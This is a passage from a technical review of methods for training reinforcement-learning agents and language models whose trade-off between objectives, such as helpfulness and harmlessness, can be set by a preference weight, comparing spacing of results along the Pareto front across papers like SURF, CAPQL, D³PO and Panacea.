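At β = 1 the results are almost evenly spaced, but the probability of complying only runs from 0.27 to 0.73. A user who puts all the weight on harmlessness still gets full compliance about a quarter of the time. At β = 0.05 the model can reach both extremes, but nearly all the change happens between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. Ten of eleven evenly spaced weights give results within 2% of an extreme. The speed formula gives a rate of change in the scores of 14.1 at w = 0.5, 1.0 at w = 0.4 and 0.02 at w = 0.3.

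A strong penalty therefore shortens the front, while a weak one makes the model change abruptly between two behaviours as the preference weight varies. A conditioned model that shows only two behaviours across eleven weights may have learned the best policy for each weight almost perfectly, or it may have failed to learn to use the weight. We can't tell which from its outputs alone.

Whether a penalty is strong depends on the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses only the ratio of reward to β. Multiplying both rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten.

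The relative scale of the two rewards also determines where the switch happens. If complying earned 3 points for helpfulness and refusing earned only 1 for harmlessness, the model would be equally likely to comply or refuse at w = 0.25. At β = 0.05, a user who asked for equal weights would almost always get full compliance.

The reference model matters too, especially when the penalty is strong. If it complies only 10% of the time, the trained model's probability of complying ranges from 0.04 to 0.23 at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the same reference model only moves the switching point from w = 0.5 to about 0.555.

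Adding a careful answer that scores (0.7, 0.7) creates a third cluster. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference model and β = 0.05, the model refuses 88% of the time at w = 0.2, gives the careful answer 96% of the time at w = 0.5, and complies 88% of the time at w = 0.8.

### Choosing weights by distance along the front

A developer can still reach the balances between bunched results by choosing different weights. In the two-response example at β = 0.05, nine weights between 0.445 and 0.555 give compliance rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Those weights are hard to find when the front is unknown.

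SURF, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, estimates them during training. It relies on arc length, the distance travelled along the front as the weight rises from 0. Dividing the arc length at w by the front's total length gives Φ(w), the fraction of the front covered by the time the weight reaches w. If Φ(0.48) = 0.3, for example, a weight of 0.48 gives the point 30% of the way along. The method works as follows:

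1. Start with evenly spaced weights.
2. Train a policy briefly at each weight, continuing from the policy in the same position in the previous round.
3. Measure each policy's scores and add up the straight-line distances between neighbouring score pairs. This gives an estimate of the arc length at each weight.
4. Draw a smooth rising curve through these estimates and divide by the total length to get a new estimate of Φ.
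5. Blend the new estimate with the old one, so that noisy scores don't move the weights too abruptly.
6. Find the weights at which the blended curve reaches equal fractions of the front, and return to step 2.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between points. The proof assumes that each weight has a unique solution and that the speed never falls to zero. When the speed is close to zero, as it is near the ends of the example at β = 0.05, the first estimate of Φ can be poor.

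The table compares evenly spaced weights with SURF on three tasks. The coefficient of variation (ideally 0) and the gap ratio (ideally 1) measure how unevenly the results are spaced.

| Task | Weights | Hypervolume | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Evenly spaced | 0.00183 | 1.09 | 17.16 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | SURF | 0.00387 | 0.08 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood | Evenly spaced | 0.240 | 0.19 | 1.75 |
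| Fishwood | SURF | 0.239 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Reddit summarization | Evenly spaced | 3.76 | 0.65 | 5.89 |
| Reddit summarization | SURF | 4.03 | 0.30 | 2.93 |

Deep Sea Treasure is a grid world in which more valuable treasures tend to take longer to reach. With evenly spaced weights, many policies followed nearly identical routes. SURF spread 16 policies along the front and more than doubled the hypervolume. Optimistic Linear Support, an established method for finding points that are best under some weighted sum, had a gap ratio of 26.85, which was worse than with evenly spaced weights.

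In Fishwood, an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood. Evenly spaced weights already covered the trade-off front well, so better spacing barely changed the hypervolume.

For the Reddit task, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter language model, at six weights with β = 0.05. Both methods had the same training budget for each weight. SURF kept the two models at the ends and moved the four weights between them. Leaving the KL penalty out of the measured scores hardly changed the results.

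The fall in the coefficient of variation is better evidence than the fall in the gap ratio, because one unusually short gap can make the ratio very large. SURF's gap ratio had a standard deviation of 5.35 across ten batches of 64 prompts. The prompts came from the training data.

The two rewards in this experiment were summary quality and faithfulness to the post, not helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues found hardly any trade-off between scorers of summary quality and faithfulness. Both spacing measures are relative to the average or smallest gap, so they can improve even if the whole front is very short.

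SURF also trains a separate policy for each weight, so these results don't show that one conditioned model can produce evenly spaced balances. But a developer could apply the same idea to a conditioned model after training by measuring its scores on a fine grid of weights to estimate Φ. Users could then choose a position along the front, and the software would convert it into a weight.

This would work only if the model responded to very small differences in weight. In the two-response example at β = 0.05, raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.50 increases the probability of complying from 0.40 to 0.50. If a model received its weight as a whole-number percentage, that probability would therefore change in steps of about ten percentage points in the middle of the front.

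### Adding a concave term to the reward

Lu and colleagues address the ties by changing the reward. Their method, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds the same bonus to every objective:

new reward = original reward + α · f(π)

The function f is strongly concave, meaning the bonus for a blend of two policies' action probabilities exceeds the average of their separate bonuses by a definite margin. In practice, f is entropy, which is highest when the policy chooses all actions equally often. The bonus makes the flat edges of the front bulge outward, so each weight has exactly one best point. This point provably moves continuously as the weight changes, and the weights together provably reach the whole modified front.

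Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so CAPQL's entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. One reason to use a trained reference for a language model instead is that sampling tokens uniformly would produce gibberish. The two-response example above has a uniform reference, so its table also describes CAPQL, with α in place of β. Because the results are continuous in the weight, they can't jump suddenly, but they can still change very steeply.

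The same trade-off therefore applies to the choice of CAPQL's strength parameter, α. A small α keeps the problem close to the original but leaves the best policy very sensitive to the weight. A large α makes the target easier to learn but moves it away from the original front. Lu and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.8 on Hopper, a simulated robot task. Larger values gave faster and more stable learning, but final performance fell at 0.8.

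CAPQL is a conditioned method because its networks take the weight as an input. But its robot experiments left out the most extreme preferences, since the weights stayed within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting. With two objectives, that limit would allow only weights between about 0.29 and 0.71.

### Smoothing the largest shortfall

On a flat front, a weighted sum finds only the two ends, but Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, can also find the points between them. If the model complies with probability p and the ideal point is (1, 1), the weighted shortfalls are w · (1 − p) for helpfulness and (1 − w) · p for harmlessness. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, which happens at p = w, so eleven evenly spaced weights give eleven evenly spaced points on the front.

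The exact match between p and w depends on the front and the scale of the scores. If complying earned 3 points for helpfulness instead of 1, and the ideal point moved accordingly, equal weights would give p = 0.75.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smooth version of this cost. With two objectives, it is:

T_τ = τ · log[ exp(w · (z_help − J_help) / τ) + exp((1 − w) · (z_harm − J_harm) / τ) ]

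The ideal point is (z_help, z_harm), and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches the larger of the two weighted shortfalls. With a larger τ, the smaller one also affects the loss, which removes the sharp corner where the larger weighted shortfall switches from one objective to the other.

In the refuse-or-comply example, the best probability of complying becomes:

p = w + τ · ln(w / (1 − w))

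If this falls outside 0 to 1, the best p is whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. At w = 0.3, the best p is 0.29 with τ = 0.01 and 0.22 with τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the model always refuses at weights below about 0.16, so heavy smoothing brings back some bunching at the ends.

Kubo and colleagues prove three results for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, where every state has some chance of being the first:

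- **Uniqueness:** If all weights are positive, each set of weights selects exactly one set of expected scores, and it lies on the Pareto front. If two different sets of scores tied for the lowest cost, their average would cost less, and it would also be achievable because the set of expected scores is convex.
- **Coverage:** Some set of positive weights selects each point on the front.
- **Lipschitz continuity:** If every weight stays above a fixed minimum, the scores never move further than a constant L times the change in the weights.

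The third result rules out jumps, but L can be so large that the result doesn't guarantee even spacing. For scores between 0 and 1, an ideal point of (1.1, 1.1), τ = 0.1 and a minimum weight of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives an L of about 6.5 million. In the refuse-or-comply example with the same settings, the scores never move more than twice as far as the weights.

To find the best policy, Kubo and colleagues repeatedly turn the cost into a temporary weighted sum that gives more weight to the objective whose shortfall currently matters most. They improve the policy on that sum, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and then recalculate the weights. Because the penalty is always relative to the previous policy, it slows each step without changing the final target. CAPQL's penalty instead pulls the policy towards the same uniform reference throughout.

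The first test used 100 weights and exact calculations on a problem with four states and two actions. Weighted sums returned only the corners of the front. CAPQL found points between them, but the settings that filled the front more densely were less accurate. The new method found points on the front and spread them more evenly.

The proofs assume a table that stores a separate probability for each action in each state. A language model has far too many states for such a table, and its parameters affect action probabilities across many states and preferences at once. Kubo and colleagues leave open how their guarantees might fail when a neural network replaces the table.

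They trained neural versions on eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions and two to six objectives. The version closest to the theory had the best average rank for hypervolume among six methods, at 1.75, against 4.12 for CAPQL and 4.25 for ordinary weighted sums. It had the highest hypervolume on three of the eight tasks. It ranked only slightly better than the next method for average utility across test weights, at 3.12 against 3.38, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

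Its average rank for spacing was 3.25, level with CAPQL and behind two other methods. But a model can score well on this measure while covering very little of the front. A model that gave the same result at every weight would get a perfect score of 0. Weighted sums and CAPQL both scored 0 on Deep Sea Treasure, but their hypervolume was less than half that of the best method.

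## How much of the front have conditioned networks covered in reinforcement learning?

Researchers have trained preference-conditioned networks on games and simulated robots since at least 2018. Some of these tasks are small enough to list every efficient trade-off between the objectives, so we can count how many a single network reaches. On easy problems, it reaches nearly all of them. When the front is concave or disconnected, coverage depends on how the user states the preference and how training uses it.

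### Giving the network a weight

Many game-playing agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a certain action now and acting well afterwards. With two objectives, the network predicts two totals for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum.

The totals depend on w because the agent's later actions do. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the network the weights as an extra input. They study weights that change over time, as prices do. A network trained only on the current weights tends to forget how to act for earlier ones, so they train the network on each stored experience with two sets of weights, the current set and one drawn at random from earlier sets.

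The stored experiences can also be too narrow, since an agent that follows one preference may never visit the states that matter for another. Abels and colleagues keep a second store of whole episodes and, when it is full, discard those that add least to the variety of total rewards.

The method was tested on Minecart, in which a cart digs two kinds of ore from five mines and is penalized for the fuel it uses. The possible preference weights fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. Only the conditioned network both adapted quickly to rare, abrupt changes in the weights and reached the best policies when the weights changed regularly.

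Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced envelope Q-learning in 2019. An ordinary update for weight w uses the best action in the next state, according to the values learned for w. The envelope update also uses values learned for other weights. Suppose training at w = 0.8 has produced a route worth (8, 1), but the best route learned at w = 0.5 is worth (3, 3). At w = 0.5, which weights both objectives equally, the weighted sums are 4.5 and 3, so the update adopts the first route immediately. A route learned for one preference can therefore help the others, but only if it is best under some weighted sum.

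Envelope Q-learning's results vary widely between tasks. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave each method half a million training steps. Envelope Q-learning came within 1% of the highest hypervolume on Fruit Tree, a game with six objectives, but reached less than a third of the highest on Minecart.

### Reaching points that no weight selects

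*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) used a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the grid world described earlier, with ten efficient choices and a front that sags inwards. A network conditioned on weights found only the two ends of the front, a treasure worth 1 after one step and a treasure worth 124 after 19 steps. Those two points still gave it 66% of the maximum hypervolume, so hypervolume is a poor measure of how much of a front a model covers.

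Dornheim's method, generalized thresholded lexicographic ordering (gTLO), takes a minimum score instead of a weight. In Deep Sea Treasure it works as follows:

1. The user sets a minimum treasure value, such as 20.
2. For each possible move, the network predicts the treasure value and the number of steps.
3. The agent keeps the moves whose predicted treasure exceeds the minimum, and takes the one with the fewest predicted steps.
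4. If no move qualifies, the agent takes the one with the highest predicted treasure.

If the treasure must be worth at least 20, the best policy collects the one worth 24 in 13 steps. Dornheim trained one network on 100 different minimums, and it found an average of 98% of the efficient choices over ten runs. The network first found the whole front after about 61,000 steps. Separate networks took about 142,000 steps, even though Dornheim had used the known front to choose their minimums.

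The eight treasures between the ends are on the front only if policies must be deterministic. An agent that chose between the two ends by coin toss would average a treasure of 62.5 in 10 steps, which is better on both objectives than a treasure of 24 in 13 steps. gTLO's advantage matters to a user who wants an intermediate result every time, as with partial help in the earlier example.

Dornheim also tested gTLO on a simulated metal press, where the network chose one of seven holding forces at each of five stages. The objectives were even walls and low material use. A network conditioned on weights found results only near the two ends of the front, while gTLO covered the range well.

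Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, avoid weighted sums in a different way. Their network takes the total reward the user wants on each objective and the number of steps in which to collect it. It learns by imitating its own past episodes:

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes.
2. For each step, the software records the state, the action taken, the rewards that followed and the number of steps left.
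3. The network learns to predict the action from the other three.
4. The agent tries out the improved network, adds the new episodes and repeats the training.

If an episode collected a treasure worth 24 in 13 steps, each of its moves becomes an example of how to get that treasure in the time remaining. The software limits the size of the dataset and keeps episodes from different parts of the front. A non-convex front is not a problem in principle, because training never ranks the episodes by a weighted sum. But the network can only build on results the agent has already reached, and the user has to ask for an achievable result.

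Reymond and colleagues look for deterministic policies because, for example, the managers of a hydroelectric dam would not accept a policy that might empty the reservoir, even if its average results were the best available. They also measure coverage more strictly than hypervolume does, by how far the learned policies fall short at the worst-covered point of the true front.

### Networks that output other networks

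Another option is to generate a new policy for each preference. A hypernetwork is a network whose outputs are the parameters of a second network. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, use one in their method, Hyper-MORL:

θ(w) = b + M · f(w)

Here θ(w) is the full list of policy parameters for weight w, and b is a list that all preferences share. A small network f turns w into ten numbers, which the matrix M converts into changes to b. M is zero for the first 15% of training, so every preference uses the same policy, trained at equal weights. The method then samples several weights at a time, runs the policy for each, and updates the hypernetwork with the average gradient.

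Shu and colleagues tested Hyper-MORL on seven simulated robot tasks, and it had the highest hypervolume on four. With the same amount of training, it beat PG-MORL, which trains a population of separate policies, on five of the seven. On a four-legged robot task, even a version that reduced f to a single number beat PG-MORL. That version's policies all lay along one line in parameter space, so a very restricted family of policies can be enough for a broad front.

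HalfCheetah, another running robot, was the exception. Many preferences gave results in one corner of the front, and two very similar preferences gave clearly different policies. Shu and colleagues attribute this to flat or inward-curving stretches of the front. But they justify using weighted sums with Lu, Herman and Yu's proof that the front has no inward curves when policies may be random.

A flat stretch would explain the bunching without contradicting that proof. An inward curve is also possible, because the robot draws each action from a normal distribution, which has only one peak, so it can't choose at random between two very different movements.

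### Difficult fronts

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed fronts to expose such failures. A simulated city planner divides resources among competing demands, and the objectives can have sudden jumps, long stretches without reward or several separate peaks. For the smaller problems, they calculated the ideal hypervolume by listing every possible allocation.

They also used an ordering score to measure whether the results followed the stated preference. They raised the weight on one objective in steps and computed the rank correlation between that weight and the objective's score. They rescaled the correlation so that 1 means perfect order and 0.5 means no relation, then averaged it over objectives and repeated tests. Because only the order counts, a language model whose compliance rate rose steadily from 50% to 51% could get a perfect ordering score.

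The table compares two conditioned methods, Pareto set learning (PSL) and the benchmark's own method, which is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a common training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Hypervolume is shown as a fraction of the ideal.

| Problem | Main difficulty | PPO hypervolume | PPO ordering | PSL hypervolume | PSL ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
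| 0 | None: smooth, convex front | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1c | Sparse rewards, non-convex front | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 2b | Local optima, front in several pieces | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 3b | Five objectives, sparse rewards, non-convex front | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 4a | Five objectives, demands that need different resources | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5c | Randomly generated problem | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

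On problem 1c, both methods put their results in nearly the right order but covered little of the front. Envelope Q-learning did even worse, with 0.07 of the ideal hypervolume and an ordering score of 0.92. One reason is that an objective may give no reward until production passes a certain level. For many preferences, the PPO network wasted resources on such an objective without reaching that level. On problem 2b, the network settled on allocations that were better than similar ones but worse than others further away. The PPO method's hypervolume on problem 1c also varied between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

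A network can achieve a high hypervolume and still give individual users poor answers. On problem 4a, 78% of PSL's results were dominated by another of its own results, so most users would have done better by stating a preference other than their own.

On a problem with 100 demands and 100 resources, Jiang and colleagues replaced the standard network with one built to process graphs. The better of two designs roughly quadrupled hypervolume but lowered the ordering score from 0.86 to 0.67.

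The benchmark tested deterministic policies, so an inward-curving front was an obstacle. Its PPO method used smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which is better suited to such fronts, but this did not make up for sparse rewards and local optima.

### How a policy comes to ignore the preference

A conditioned network can also respond to every preference with the same safe, average behaviour. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) attributes this to two faults in training and proposes decomposed, diversity-driven policy optimization (D³PO) to correct them.

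The first concerns the way PPO limits its updates. For each action the agent took, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the result was than expected. It also calculates ρ, the action's new probability divided by its old one. The objective it maximizes is the average of:

min{ ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A }

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If A is positive, the gradient becomes zero once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, which stops the action from becoming much more likely in one update. If A is negative, training can still make the action less likely.

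Most methods combine the objectives before clipping. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on the other, with equal weights. The combined advantage is +0.05, so once the probability ratio ρ exceeds 1 + ε, the action has no further effect on training. D³PO clips each objective separately and then applies the weights. Above 1 + ε, the positive part contributes nothing, but the negative part still contributes −0.45 and makes the action less likely.

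In the robot tasks, combining the advantages first cancelled up to 60–65% of their total size, and the gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36–53% of training steps. This cancellation may be harmless, because an action that helps one objective and harms another should have a small combined advantage. The paper also proves that combining the advantages first or later gives the same gradient while ρ stays within its limits. In the example, D³PO makes an action less likely even though that action is slightly beneficial at equal weights. D³PO's benefit may come from restraining large updates when the objectives conflict.

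The second fault is that nothing in the usual objective directly rewards the network for treating preferences differently. D³PO therefore adds a penalty. For each preference w, it picks a nearby preference w′ and calculates:

( KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − α · ‖w − w′‖₁ )²

Here s is the state, and ‖w − w′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the preference weights. The penalty is zero when the difference between the two action distributions is proportional to the difference between the preferences. It is always positive for a network that ignores the preference.

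The clearest evidence comes from Humanoid, a simulated walking robot that trades speed against energy use. With both the diversity penalty and the separate limits, the hypervolume was 3.76 (in units of 100,000). It fell to 2.32 without the penalty and 1.50 without the limits, and in both cases all preferences led to the same point. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered, since hypervolume stayed between 3.72 and 3.76 over a hundredfold range. The gains were much smaller on a hopping robot, where the full method scored 1.30 and the reduced versions 1.23 and 1.22.

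The penalty measures differences in actions, not results, so a robot could satisfy it by moving its arms differently while its speed and energy use stayed the same. It also penalises similar behaviour where one policy is best for a range of weights, as in Minecart. According to the D³PO paper, the task's rewards should outweigh the penalty in such cases.

### Why non-linear objectives failed inside PPO

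D³PO still uses weighted sums, so it can't reach points that no weighted sum selects. Its designers tried several non-linear alternatives and found none that trained stably. Besides the smooth maximum described earlier, they tried three others:

- **Adding the gap to a known good result:** They added the distance to a point on the front to each advantage. But the added term was the same for every action in a given state, so it didn't show which action would close the gap.
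- **Weights based on bargaining theory:** An objective received more weight when its expected reward was close to the worst acceptable level. Small errors in the estimated reward then caused large swings in the weights.
- **Switching between rules:** They combined the objectives non-linearly only when PPO's limit was inactive. The effective weights then jumped whenever the limit switched on or off.

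They trace these failures to PPO's limit, which assumes that the size of an update depends on the advantage in a fixed way. This is plausible, but the appendix gives no measurements for the failed versions. Those versions changed the advantages or the way PPO combined its losses, whereas the GraphAllocBench method calculated a non-linear reward first and gave it to PPO as an ordinary reward. That method reached the full ideal hypervolume on problem 0 and 99% of it on problem 2a, so the failures don't rule out non-linear objectives in PPO altogether.

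### One network or a population?

Liu and colleagues argue against conditioning altogether because the number of weight combinations grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and training a shared network for one preference can undo its training for another. They add that a conditioned network may give a dominated result for a preference it did not see in training.

Their alternative, C-MORL, builds a population of separate policies:

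1. Train a few policies, each for a fixed set of weights.
2. Find the policies with the largest gaps around them on the front.
3. Continue training each of these to improve one objective, while keeping the others above a set fraction of their current scores.
4. Add the new policies to the collection, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. When a user states a preference, run the stored policy with the highest weighted sum.

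C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks tested, though sometimes by a small margin. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, where the scaling argument should matter most, the conditioned method Q-Pensieve reached 92% of C-MORL's hypervolume. Two population methods did not finish within 100 hours.

Step 5 also limits what C-MORL can deliver, because a weighted sum would never select a policy on an inward-curving part of the front for a user, even though step 3 could find one. A conditioned network can avoid dominated results in much the same way as C-MORL does, if its developer measures its results at many weights, discards the dominated ones, and gives each user the best of the rest.

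According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, C-MORL's published results understate how much training it used, because six to eight processes each ran for the stated number of steps. The paper reports that, with equal amounts of training, D³PO reached a hypervolume of 7.77 on the nine-objective task and C-MORL reached 6.38. D³PO used 16,887 parameters, against about 3 million for C-MORL's collection of policies, and produced more than 2,000 distinct efficient results, while C-MORL stored at most 200 policies.

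Part of this comparison is unreliable. The paper reports running every method with the same budget on newer versions of the tasks, yet several of its results for older methods match those of Liu and colleagues digit for digit. On the two-objective hopping task, its figures for a method called PreCo are the ones Liu and colleagues reported for a different method, GPI-LS. The experiments that remove parts of D³PO are better evidence because they don't depend on these figures.

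GraphAllocBench also seems to weaken the scaling argument. On a simple problem with 20 objectives, a conditioned network had an ordering score of 0.89 after a million steps. But each objective depended on a separate product and rose steadily with it, so the test shows only that having many objectives doesn't by itself make conditioning fail.

### What carries over to language models

A language model typically gives one response, which the reward models score once it is complete. This suits gTLO, which needs episodes of limited length and a reward that stays at zero until the last step for any objective that must reach a minimum. It also suits methods that learn from past results, because a fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score, whereas a high score in a game with random events may be luck.

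Envelope Q-learning is harder to transfer to RLHF, because it updates each state's value using predictions for the next state, while RLHF can learn directly from the score of a finished response. Reusing experience across weights transfers more easily, because once two reward models have scored a response, a developer can calculate its weighted reward for any preference without generating it again.

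Language models also start from a very different point. The D³PO networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, had to learn to walk while learning what the preference weights meant. A pretrained language model can already refuse, comply and follow an instruction to be cautious, so it may need much less exploration to find the main behaviours. But it may respond to the wording of a preference without distinguishing 60% from 70%, and a KL penalty can keep its behaviour close to the original.

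D³PO's diversity penalty would need to change for text. Two refusals can use different words and be equally harmless, so a model could satisfy the penalty by rephrasing its answers. A penalty that compares expected reward scores at different preferences would be closer to what users want.

Nobody knows the true front for a large language model, so researchers can't calculate the share of efficient balances a conditioned model reaches, as Dornheim did, or compare its hypervolume with the ideal. They can compare it with models trained separately for each weight, but those may miss the same balances. The ordering score and the share of non-dominated results don't require a known front, but both can be high when coverage is poor. On problem 1c of GraphAllocBench, the conditioned method PD-MORL had an ordering score of 0.94, and 88% of its results were non-dominated, yet it reached only 14% of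 the ideal hypervolume.

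## How is one language model trained to follow a preference weight?

Researchers train most weight-conditioned language models with the same basic loop. At each step, the software draws a preference weight w at random, gives it to the model, and updates the model to do better on the objective for that weight. Over many steps, this maximizes an average over weights:

E_w[ w · J_help(π_w) + (1 − w) · J_harm(π_w) ]

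Here π_w is the model's distribution over responses given w, and both scores usually include a KL penalty. After training, a user can supply any weight, including ones not used in training.

The methods differ mainly in how they use the preference weight. Some use it to change the model's parameters, some put it in the prompt, and some give it to a second model that guides the first.

### Learning from pairs instead of scores

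Several of these methods replace reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no separate reward model. It takes the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z

A language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for each response. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If people preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, the loss is:

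L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻) ] )

Minimizing this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. With two objectives, each pair can have one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and training minimizes w · L_help + (1 − w) · L_harm.

Suppose the more helpful response in a pair is also the more harmful one. The combined loss is then lowest when the ratio of the more helpful response's probability to the other's is (w / (1 − w))^(1/β) times as large in the trained model as in the reference model. At β = 0.1, which two of the methods below use, this factor is 1 at w = 0.5 and about 58 at w = 0.6. DPO with a small β can therefore switch between behaviours as abruptly as RLHF with a weak KL penalty.

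### Writing the weight into the parameters

A 7-billion-parameter model has far too many parameters to generate a new set for every preference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number by freezing each of the model's weight matrices, W₀, and learning a small correction to it. For Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, these corrections still total nearly 20 million parameters.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, let the preference control only a few numbers in each correction. They write the correction in the form of a singular value decomposition:

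W = W₀ + U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, set how strongly each pair of directions counts. Panacea reserves one entry for each objective:

Σ = diag(σ₁, …, σ₈, s · w, s · (1 − w))

The first eight entries are the same for all preferences. The last two strengthen one pair of directions and weaken another as w rises. Training works as follows:

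1. Draw a weight w, choosing 0 and 1 more often than other values.
2. Write w into the adapted matrices in every layer.
3. Calculate the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives, using either RLHF or DPO.
4. Combine the two objectives according to w.
5. Update U, V, the eight shared singular values and the scaling factor s, leaving W₀ frozen.

Training sets a separate scaling factor for the preference weight in each matrix. The shared singular values were usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled preference weight of 0.5 would have been far larger. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the scale in advance, every value they tried gave a much worse front.

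The Panacea experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used BeaverTails and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 that had already been trained to follow instructions. They did not use ready-made chat models because safety training had made those models hard to steer towards helping with hazardous requests. The table compares Panacea, trained with weighted sums, with a baseline that trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters according to w.

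| Starting model | Training | Hypervolume, averaged models | Hypervolume, Panacea | Inner product, averaged models | Inner product, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | RLHF | 517 | 915 | 11.26 | 14.27 |
| Llama 2 | RLHF | 519 | 840 | 8.59 | 14.68 |
| Llama 1 | DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.639 |
| Llama 2 | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.641 | 0.653 |

The RLHF rows are better evidence because reward models scored responses that the trained models had written. For models trained with DPO, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the model's implied reward ranked labelled pairs correctly. A model can rank existing responses well without writing good ones, and Panacea's advantage on this measure was small.

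With Llama 1 and RLHF, Panacea also produced a better front than eleven separately trained models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one objective helped with the other. A shared model can't beat a fully trained separate model of the same class on that model's own weighted objective, so the separate models probably hadn't reached their optimum. The comparison shows that shared training can work better in practice, but not that it extends the achievable front.

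In one of their examples, the user asks about ways to steal a car, and the model's behaviour changes gradually as w increases. At w = 0 the model refuses, and at w = 0.25 it vaguely describes who steals cars and how. At w = 0.5 it mentions tools such as bolt cutters, and at higher weights it adds more methods and advice on preventing theft.

### Mixing copies of the parameters

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, introduced a more general method, CLP, that keeps a copy of some parameters for each reward and mixes them:

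θ_w = w · θ₁ + (1 − w) · θ₂

At each step, CLP draws a weight w, mixes the two copies according to it, generates responses with the mixed model, and updates both copies through the mixture. A copy's update is proportional to its weight, so at w = 1 only the first copy changes. CLP can also take the strength of the KL penalty as an input by mixing in the reference model's parameters.

With two objectives, both CLP and Panacea move the model along a straight line in parameter space as w changes. In Panacea, the two ends of that line differ along only two pairs of directions in each matrix, whereas CLP's copies can differ in any way. Wang and colleagues tested CLP with copies of the whole model, of the attention layers only, and of the final layer only.

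Mixing copies resembles averaging separately trained models, but CLP also trains the mixtures. Wang and colleagues illustrate why this matters with three responses that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two rewards. Without a KL penalty, a model trained on only one reward always gives the response that scores 1 on it. Blending the two models' output probabilities therefore can't produce the third response, although it is best when the rewards are weighted equally.

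A KL penalty would leave the third response some probability in both models, so an exact blend of their log-probabilities could recover that response. But the probability would be about 2 in 100 billion, too small for ordinary training to estimate accurately, at the penalty strength Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments and with a reference model that gives all three responses equally often.

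The experiments were on summarization, not helpfulness and harmlessness. The main ones used BBC news articles and a 220-million-parameter model from T5, an older family of language models. One reward, factual consistency, favoured short summaries. The other two, similarity to a human-written summary and a learned score of summary quality, favoured longer ones. The weights were drawn uniformly, and every method was trained for the same number of steps.

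With two rewards, CLP mostly dominated the averaged models. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as copying the whole model and added about 20% to memory use. Copying only the final layer gave results that clustered together. With three rewards, separately trained models did better when all the weight was on one reward, but full CLP did better at the weights in between.

### What does Panacea's theorem prove?

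Zhong and colleagues also present a theorem, numbered 4.1, according to which Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front with either weighted sums or Tchebycheff scalarization. It has two assumptions, which they describe as easy to satisfy:

- **Optimality at every weight:** For every preference, the Panacea model can bring the combined objective to its maximum.
- **Full expressiveness:** For a given preference, the model can represent every probability distribution over responses.

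For weighted sums, the proof starts with the convexity result that, for flexible models that sample their responses, every Pareto optimal point maximizes some weighted sum. This result is about which policies exist and which of them a weighted sum can select, so it would apply equally to separate models. The next step is that training maximizes the average weighted sum over all preferences. If the model can be optimal at every weight, it reaches this maximum only by being optimal at almost every weight.

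The convexity part of the argument needs correcting, because Zhong and colleagues treat a mixture's score as the average of the two policies' scores. This is exact for expected rewards. With a KL penalty, the mixture scores at least as well as the average, which is enough for the argument, but with DPO it can score worse.

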